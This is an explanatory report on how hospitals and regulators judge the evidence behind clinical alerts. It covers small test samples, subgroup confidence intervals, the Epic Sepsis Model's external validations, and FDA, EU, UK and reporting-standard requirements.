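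The same thing happens when a hospital compares several alerts and keeps the best. If five alerts all have a true sensitivity of 80% and the hospital tests each on a separate set of ten events, the highest of the five measured sensitivities will average 93%. This mostly affects the case for deciding by expected benefit, where the hospital picks the option with the highest estimated benefit. The pick may still be right, but its estimated benefit will usually be too high.

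Rutjes (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, reports a lack of evidence on how arbitrary thresholds affect results. The usual solution is to fix the threshold on one set of cases and measure performance on another. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, did this for a small language model that diagnoses patients. They wanted to accept its most confident diagnoses automatically and send the rest to a clinician. They fixed the threshold on calibration cases and allowed automatic acceptance only if the one-sided lower limit for the share of correct diagnoses reached 95%.

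The method also shows that high accuracy in one group of patients does not guarantee high accuracy in another. The model was right in 84% of common acute cases, 92% of liver cancer cases and 48% of cases from a mixture of specialties. For the mixed cases, the procedure accepted nothing automatically and sent every patient to a clinician. A hospital that had tested the model only on liver cancer cases would not have learned how poorly it did on the mixed cases.

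### Subgroups with almost no events

The Boston researchers used Riley and colleagues' method to calculate the minimum size of their study, and they far exceeded it. But only one of the 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. The C-statistic for this subgroup was 0.80 (interval 0.78 to 0.81). There was also one case under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, but the C-statistic was 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05).

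Both intervals are very narrow, but each is based on one septic patient. With a single event, the C-statistic is the share of the other patients who had lower scores. The team used a bootstrap, so every resample that included a septic patient included the same one. The intervals therefore reflect only the variation among the women without sepsis.

Monitoring after launch won't fill this gap soon. At one obstetric event per five-and-a-half-month study period, those nine hospitals would need more than four years to collect ten. Until then, a hospital has to rely on evidence from other patients or leave the alert off in obstetrics.

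A subgroup result can sometimes suggest what to change. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, sensitivity was only 35% in patients under 34, but their C-statistic was 0.87, about the same as for all patients. The software ranked young patients well, so the low sensitivity was probably due to the threshold. The same threshold of 25 gave a specificity of 99% in patients under 34 and 68% in those over 69. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their sepsis, but the team had only 54 events to use in choosing one. By Whittle and colleagues' formula, estimating a sensitivity of 35% with an interval ten percentage points wide takes about 350 events, or roughly 16 months of patients at the same three hospitals.

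### The first Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. The team studied 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all hospitalizations, and 12% of those involved sepsis. The C-statistic was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

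The model's performance did not carry over to these patients, and a small sample was not the cause. With 2,552 events, the interval for the sensitivity runs only from 31% to 35%. Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the model. It could have tested ten times as many in the same way and got much the same figure, with a narrower interval.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the difference. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. Singh said the two teams had defined the onset and timing of sepsis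 differently, and did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation.

Other studies support this explanation. The Boston researchers cite a later validation that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found a C-statistic of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also cite a 2024 study in which the C-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.47, below the 0.50 expected from a coin toss, when researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment began.

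Epic disputed the Michigan findings, and Jercich reports its main objections in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, when doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It also said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.

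The first objection is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but caught fewer than 33% of the septic patients. It would also have left the C-statistic unchanged, since that measure covers every threshold. The objection about tuning is fairer, but it implies that hospitals should not have relied on Epic's published figures without doing their own tests.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model had flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, or about 38 for each of them. The alert could reasonably be considered worth using if checking a patient takes a few minutes and early antibiotics save lives, but that would not support the accuracy figures.

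The model also performed poorly elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled C-statistic was 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). Nine of the sites were hospitals in the same network, and their C-statistics ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The lowest came from the hospital with the most data, where about 28,000 admissions involved sepsis.

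In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. The alert appeared in 41% of visits that involved sepsis, but sensitivity was 14.7% when the team counted only alerts within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Some of Epic's other tools, such as its deterioration index, transferred better. Patel and colleagues found a pooled C-statistic of 0.79 for the index, close to the average of 0.80 in Epic's own figures. Still, results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so even an accurate average could have been a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital.

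### The revised model

Epic trained the second version to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition and let hospitals retrain it on their own records. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most studies in the 2026 review covered first-generation models, which is true of the sepsis results.

This time, independent results were similar to the developer's. Epic had reported C-statistics of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, and the Boston trial found 0.89. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background on the same patients, and its C-statistic was 0.65 to 0.84. At a sensitivity of 60%, 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's.

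Epic says much of the model's ability to handle differences between hospitals comes from local retraining. But Tuttle and colleagues found a C-statistic of 0.86 per stay using the version without retraining. Replacing billing codes with a better definition may have mattered as much as retraining, though the comparison is rough because the patients and the organ-failure score differed.

The four health systems still got very different results from the same software. The fourth column of the next table gives each system's positive predictive value, recalculated with the formula as if 3.3% of its patients had sepsis, the average for the whole study.

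| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Measured predictive value | Predictive value at 3.3% sepsis | Septic patients left out | Sensitivity if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 11% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 26% | 15% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 25% | 24% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 20% | 32% | 20.0% | 48% |

The differences in predictive value grow after this adjustment, even though predictive value depends heavily on the event rate. Oregon had the highest measured value mainly because it had the most sepsis. MetroHealth performed best of the four, but its low sepsis rate had reduced its measured value. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital, and that it does less well at specialist centres with complicated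 patients.

The last two columns show the effect of an exclusion. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic during that time. At Michigan, these were 30.1% of all septic patients. The study set each threshold to catch 60% of the remaining septic patients, which at Michigan is only 42% of all septic patients. Some of those left out were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital that expected to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would catch fewer.

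### How far results vary between hospitals

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies of sepsis models, most of which used old records. The pooled C-statistic was 0.913, with a confidence interval for the average across studies from 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, which estimates how a similar model would do on a hospital's own patients, runs from 0.660 to 0.983, so the model could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect there.

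The two intervals differ because a prediction interval includes the real variation between settings:

half-width of the prediction interval ≈ 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true results across settings. The calculation uses a transformed scale that keeps the limits between 0 and 1. Adding studies reduces SE but not τ. With Lee and colleagues' figures, an unlimited number of further studies would raise the lower end of the prediction interval only from 0.66 to about 0.68.

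Even that range may be too favourable. When a study reported several models, the reviewers generally used the best clinically relevant one or the one its researchers had named as primary. Many of the studies also used the same public collections of patient records, so the 34 results came from fewer than 34 separate groups of patients. AITRICS, one of the institutions behind the review, sells medical AI.

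Results vary within a hospital too. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the Boston trial found a C-statistic of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients already have abnormal readings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined which measurements were associated with sepsis in nine services of one hospital. About 95% of the measurements were significant in the emergency department and 38% in intensive care, and only lactate was significant in all nine services. Services with fewer patients tend to have fewer significant results, so patient numbers may explain part of that gap. But scores based on fixed rules also did worse in services where the measurements they use were less informative, while the performance of machine-learning models fell less.

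For a hospital that decides by expected benefit, this variation limits how much a prior from elsewhere can be worth. If the average sensitivity across hospitals is μ and the true values have a standard deviation of σ, the evidence from all the other hospitals is worth at most

μ × (1 − μ) ÷ σ² − 1 local events

If sensitivity averages 80% across hospitals with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the outside evidence counts as much as 15 events from the hospital's own patients, even if the average comes from 10,000 events. Ten local events would then get 40% of the weight in the combined estimate. If the standard deviation were only five points, the outside evidence would count as 63 events, and the ten local events would get 14% of the weight. Few alerts have results from enough hospitals to estimate this standard deviation well, so a hospital should try both values and see whether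 its decision changes.

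## What regulators, reporting standards and hospitals require

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain review only some alerts, so a hospital can't assume that one has checked an alert's test. None sets a general minimum number of events for these tests. In the United States, whether an alert needs review depends mostly on its purpose and on how quickly clinicians have to act on it.

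### Which alerts are medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

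1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

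None of the criteria concerns accuracy, so a drug-interaction alert could be exempt even if it misses half of all dangerous pairs, and a sepsis alert that catches nearly every case is still a device.

The guidance lists drug-interaction notices among its examples of exempt software. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), applies the criteria to sepsis and deterioration alerts.

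| Criterion | Drug-interaction alert | Sepsis alert | Deterioration alert based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 2. Medical information | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 3. Recommendations | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Independent review | Meets if the basis is clear | Fails | Fails |
| Result | Exempt | Device | Device |

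When a doctor prescribes ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the alert can name both drugs and cite the official labelling, and the doctor has time to check it. A sepsis alert fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely too heavily on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert fired. The usual net-benefit formula leaves out the harm from this second error.

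Small differences in purpose can change whether software counts as a device. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin is exempt if it meets the fourth criterion. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, although both may use the same patient's record.

The four criteria are law, but FDA's interpretation of them is not. In the guidance it reissued on January 29, FDA (2026) describes its guidance documents as recommendations unless they cite a legal requirement. A vendor can interpret the criteria differently, but risks FDA treating its product as an unauthorised device.

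### What changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from 2022, FDA generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options, which made little sense when only one was medically reasonable. FDA still holds that software with a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

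For example, FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, FDA still intends to regulate it as a device. The new policy therefore does not cover a sepsis alert, which would still fail the fourth criterion if it gave only one recommendation.

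FDA also moved its rule on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The law firm Covington concludes that the agency's approach to alerts for urgent decisions is unchanged in practice. It also notes that FDA has not defined "time-critical" or "clinically appropriate". A 24-hour prediction is clearly too urgent to be exempt, but a vendor can't be sure whether an alert that predicts deterioration within three days is exempt.

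FDA changed the wording again within the month. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reported that the January 6 version had dropped the discussion of automation bias, but the January 29 version contains one. The law firm also noted that FDA had published the first version without asking for public comment, which might give opponents grounds to challenge it in court. A vendor that classified its alert in early January should check that classification against the later text.

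FDA recommends that exempt vendors meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the data they used and the results of any clinical validation, including groups of patients in whom performance was untested or highly variable. It does not specify a number of cases or a confidence interval. A vendor could follow this advice by fully describing a test on ten events, and clinicians would have to work out for themselves how little the test established.

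### FDA's advice on reporting test results

FDA's main statistical advice for devices that give a yes-or-no result is its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests. An alert that either fires or stays silent fits that description, although FDA developed the guidance mainly for laboratory tests. FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with two-sided 95% confidence intervals, and giving each result as both a fraction and a percentage. In the guidance's worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 patients with a condition, a sensitivity of 86.3% with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%.

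Reporting the fraction is probably the most useful of these recommendations, because "8/10" looks much less impressive than "80%". The guidance explicitly excludes study design, so it has no rule for how many patients to test. It is also non-binding.

FDA takes a firm position on some practices that can make a small test look better than it was. It recommends reporting how many patients the tester planned to include, how many they tested and how many they left out of the analysis. Results from healthy people should not count towards specificity if the test is not meant for them. For rare conditions, FDA advises manufacturers to consult it before adding positive cases, and warns that stored samples may not support a sensitivity claim if they do not represent the intended patients.

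Another practice, called discrepant resolution, largely prompted the guidance. The tester compares the new test with an imperfect standard, rechecks only the cases where the two disagree, and corrects the results. On the imaginary ward, a checklist identified 100 events, of which the alert caught 80. Suppose clinicians reread the 515 charts on which the alert and the checklist disagreed, and decide that 40 of the 495 "false alerts" were real sepsis and 10 of the 20 "missed events" were not. The alert is now counted as catching 120 of 130 events, which raises its sensitivity from 80% to 92%.

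But nobody has reread the 9,405 charts on which the alert and the checklist agreed that there was no sepsis. If 0.5% of those patients did have it, the alert missed another 47 events and its sensitivity is 68%. FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by rechecking only the disagreements. Reviewing the charts of 50 false alerts from COMPOSER-LLM was a good way to learn what the false alerts were, but it would have been wrong to add the 31 patients with suspected infection to the true positives, because only disagreements had been rechecked.

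### Testing planned updates

A language model or risk score may change several times after its first test. Under FDA's 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer's original application for an AI device can describe future changes and the method for testing each one. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The size of the test set is something to settle in the plan, and the guidance sets no universal minimum.

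The size of the test set matters a great deal when a manufacturer expects to make many changes. Suppose a plan allows any update that catches at least 26 of 30 events. An update with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass 82% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass 26% of the time. If the manufacturer tried four different updates with a true sensitivity of 80%, each on 30 new events, at least one would pass 69% of the time. A plan should therefore set a passing score and also either limit the number of attempts or require more events.

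### Binding rules for two kinds of software

The FDA puts most AI devices in class II, the moderate-risk class. When it authorises a new type of class II device, it sets special controls, which are legally binding requirements for every product of that type.

One such type covers software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. The FDA created it in April 2024 when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore (FDA, 2024). Software of this type may include alarms, but clinicians are not supposed to rely on it alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis (FDA, *Sepsis ImmunoScore*).

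Another type is software that looks for signs of heart disease and suggests further tests. The first product was Viz HCM, which examines electrocardiograms for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The Federal Register notice classifying this type appears under September 10, 2026, in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026).

The special controls in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* are more demanding than the 2007 guidance:

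- The manufacturer must test the software on real patients' data that it did not use in development.
- The data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that did not supply training data.
- The test must include "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" to characterise performance and confidence intervals for each group.
- The manufacturer must justify its performance goals by the risks of follow-up testing.
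- The labelling must state the expected minimum performance.

The only number in this list is the number of sites, three. FDA's decision on Viz HCM shows how the agency applied the other requirements. The test included 3,196 electrocardiograms, 291 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Two of the three hospitals were in the Boston area, and the third was in nearby Salem, Massachusetts.

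| Patients with the condition | Caught | Sensitivity | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 199 of 291 | 68.4% | 62.8% to 73.5% |
| Salem | 42 of 73 | 57.5% | 46.1% to 68.2% |
| Women | 85 of 139 | 61.2% | 52.8% to 68.9% |
| Men | 114 of 152 | 75.0% | 67.5% to 81.2% |
| Black patients | 20 of 31 | 64.5% | 46.9% to 79.0% |
| Asian patients | 11 of 15 | 73.3% | 47.6% to 89.5% |
| Hispanic patients | 7 of 7 | 100% | 59.6% to 105.0% |

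A test set can evidently have "sufficient numbers" and still give a wide interval. This one included only seven Hispanic patients with the condition, and the published upper limit for their sensitivity is 105%, an impossible value produced by the Agresti-Coull formula. The exact interval runs from 59% to 100%. The requirement made the manufacturer publish these counts, so a hospital with many Hispanic patients can see how little evidence there is about sensitivity in that group.

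The software's whole interval lies below 80%, so it would also have failed to meet the 80% minimum that Carter and colleagues set for their electrocardiogram software. FDA accepted it after weighing benefits against risks. The condition is hard to diagnose, the software flags people for further tests and cannot rule the condition out, and FDA judged those tests to be low-risk.

FDA's summary also correctly accounts for the test set being enriched with patients who had the condition. In the test, 224 electrocardiograms set off a notification and 199 of those patients had the condition, so 89% of notifications were right. A manufacturer that advertised this figure would have badly misled hospitals, because 9% of the test patients had the condition, compared with an assumed 0.2% in ordinary use. For ordinary use, the summary gives a positive predictive value of 13.7%, or about six false notifications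 for every true one.

The reference standard was weaker. One cardiologist reviewed each case, and a second checked only 60. Patients could be classified as not having hypertrophic cardiomyopathy simply because their charts did not mention it. Since many people with the condition don't know they have it, a few of the 25 notifications counted as false may have been correct.

### Proposals for generative AI

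The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI. On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the proposal and wants FDA to use it in setting expectations for evidence. A sepsis alert would presumably score low on independence, because a clinician decides what to do, and high on severity, because a missed case can be fatal. These scores could help FDA decide which devices need the most evidence, but someone would still have to translate them into a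 required number of events.

The paper also proposes confidential files about the general-purpose models that device makers build on. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that a model's developer could voluntarily give FDA information without making it public. This would help FDA, but a hospital would still need another way to learn whether the model behind its alert had changed since the test.

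*GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments offering competing advice. Until FDA adopts new rules, the existing criteria apply to language models as they do to other software. Covington notes that the January guidance does not address AI directly. A vendor that sold a system like COMPOSER-LLM would probably have to treat it as a device because it warns of sepsis, whether or not it used a language model.

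The rules are less certain for hospitals that build their own alerts. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Such rules could reasonably require less evidence before launch and more monitoring afterwards, since these hospitals control the software and can turn it off.

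### The federal rule on health-record software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, applies to developers of certified health-record software. From January 2025, it required those that supplied predictive tools to give users information about how the tools were built and tested, including external validation and measures of performance. The rule covers many alerts regardless of whether FDA regards them as devices.

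The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum number of events or minimum level of performance, so a developer could comply with poor results. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital can make the information a condition of purchase regardless of the federal rule. It should ask specifically for the number of events, because a list of performance measures can leave that out.

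### Europe and Britain

The European Union treats more alerts as medical devices than the United States does, so a drug-interaction alert that is exempt in the US could be regulated in the EU. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. The regulation is binding, but it doesn't set an amount of testing. The manufacturer has to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence needed, so two manufacturers of sepsis alerts could justify testing on very different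 numbers of sepsis events.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for manufacturers of AI that already needs an independent assessment as a medical device. They will have to use test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum number of events for the test data and no minimum accuracy. These duties are not yet in force. The original timetable applied them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

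High accuracy means little when the event is rare. The Act refers to "relevant accuracy metrics", so a manufacturer can and should report sensitivity and positive predictive value instead.

Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules that put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move some software into higher classes. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In England, mandatory National Health Service safety standards require both the manufacturer and the organisation installing the software to assess its hazards. These standards cover risk management but do not set a sample size.

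### Standards for published studies

Several international groups have written checklists for researchers who publish tests of medical software. Many journals require researchers to follow them, but no law does.

| Standard | Studies it covers | Number of patients | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy of diagnostic AI | State the intended number and how it was determined | Report them |
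| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development and testing of prediction models | Explain the number and justify why it was sufficient | Report them, including for key subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of prediction-model studies by other people | Judge whether it was adequate | Consider them when judging the analysis |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in real care | Explain how the numbers of patients and users were chosen | No required width |

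Suppose a team tests a sepsis alert on ten patients with sepsis and reports that the alert caught all ten (95% interval 69% to 100%) and that the team used every available case. That report is honest and would meet STARD-AI's requests on sample size and intervals, but it would not rule out the possibility that the alert misses three in ten cases.

TRIPOD+AI calls for more, since "all the cases available" explains the number of cases but does not show that it was sufficient. Gary Collins, who led the work on TRIPOD+AI, is one of the statisticians who favour calculating a minimum. But a checklist can only call for a justification, and a team could give a weak one. The Kawasaki disease study, for example, reported its calculation properly, but the calculation contained inconsistent assumptions.

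PROBAST+AI comes closest to a test of adequacy, because people other than the researchers use it to judge the study. The original PROBAST tool, published in 2019, suggested that a validation study include at least 100 patients with the event. A hospital can still buy the software after a poor rating, but the rating can keep a reviewer from treating a result based on ten events as strong evidence.

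DECIDE-AI is deliberately less strict about sample size. Early live studies are not designed to prove accuracy, so a vendor that cites one as proof is misusing it.

### Who decides in a hospital

When no regulator reviews an alert, the hospital decides whether to use it. A committee of clinicians, managers and IT staff usually makes the decision, but in a small hospital one person may make it.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight, ask vendors how they tested their products, check performance locally and keep monitoring it. The guidance covers AI tools broadly, including alerts that the FDA exempts. It is voluntary and does not require a minimum number of events, a confidence interval or a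 minimum level of performance.

Small hospitals see few events, so guidance on combining local results with larger studies would help them more than a general instruction to validate.

The Leapfrog Group, an American body, does set a pass mark of 60% for its simulated prescriptions. The mark applies to the measured score, not to the lower confidence limit, so catching 30 of 50 dangerous orders is enough. The standard is also voluntary, but public ratings give hospitals a reason to meet it.

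| Rule or standard | Alerts covered | Minimum number of events | Interval or floor | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Those that meet the four criteria | None | None | The law is, FDA's guidance is not |
| FDA's 2007 guidance | Devices with a yes-or-no result | None | 95% interval, no floor | No |
| Special controls for heart software | That type of device | "Sufficient" in each important group | Intervals by group, and goals that the manufacturer justifies | Yes |
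| US health-record rule, HTI-1 | Predictive tools supplied with certified records | None | None | Yes, but proposed for removal in December 2025 |
| EU device regulation | Most alerts based on patient data | Manufacturer must justify its evidence | No general floor | Yes |
| UK device regulations | Software with a medical purpose | None | No general floor | Yes |
| STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI | Published studies | None, but researchers must explain the number | Interval, no floor | Only if a journal requires them |
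| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | AI tools in hospitals | None | None | No |
| Leapfrog Group | Medication-ordering alerts | Fixed set of test orders | Score of 60%, no interval | No |

### What FDA-cleared devices disclose

A hospital may not be able to find out how many participants an FDA-cleared device was tested on. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA's public documents on 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. The documents gave no sample size for 368 of them, or 53.3%. (The abstract gives 385, which does not match the percentage.) Among the other 323, the median was 300 participants, half had between 135 and 700, and the range was from 5 to 374,160.

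Even these figures count all participants, including those without the condition. If half of 300 participants had the condition and the software caught 80% of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 73% to 86%. If 10% had it, the estimate would be based on only 30 participants and the interval would run from 61% to 92%. If 1% had it, the estimate would be based on about three. A test on five participants could at best show a sensitivity above 48%, and only if all five had the condition and the software caught every one.

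Only 24% of the public summaries that Lin and colleagues studied gave a sensitivity, and 6% gave a positive predictive value. Manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries leave out, and FDA may have seen more in the applications. About 97% of the devices went through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not always require new clinical evidence. More than three-quarters were radiology devices, and software that only sharpens an image has no sensitivity to report. However, a hospital usually has only the public documents and whatever the vendor chooses to send.

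Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices listed up to August 2024, many of them the same ones.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 55.9% |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 24.1% |
| Documents do not say | 180 | 19.9% |

Of the 903 devices, 505 had a study and 183 of those had a published sensitivity, about one in five of the total. Only 41 studies were described as prospective and another 12 as randomised, while 259 had no stated design. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so a hospital usually could not find out whether an alert worked in young patients.

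Disclosure has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had been checked for differences between groups of patients, up from 3% of those cleared earlier. The share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

In Windecker and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those that explicitly had none. This difference is weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, because hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a bad battery. Manufacturers had recalled about 12% of devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software.

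Recalls and incident reports are also a poor way to discover low sensitivity, because when an alert misses a patient with sepsis, for example, nothing on the screen shows the clinician that it failed. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports involving 36 of the 691 devices, and 458 of those reports were about malfunctions. Of the 40 recalled devices they list, only one has low sensitivity as the reason for its recall.
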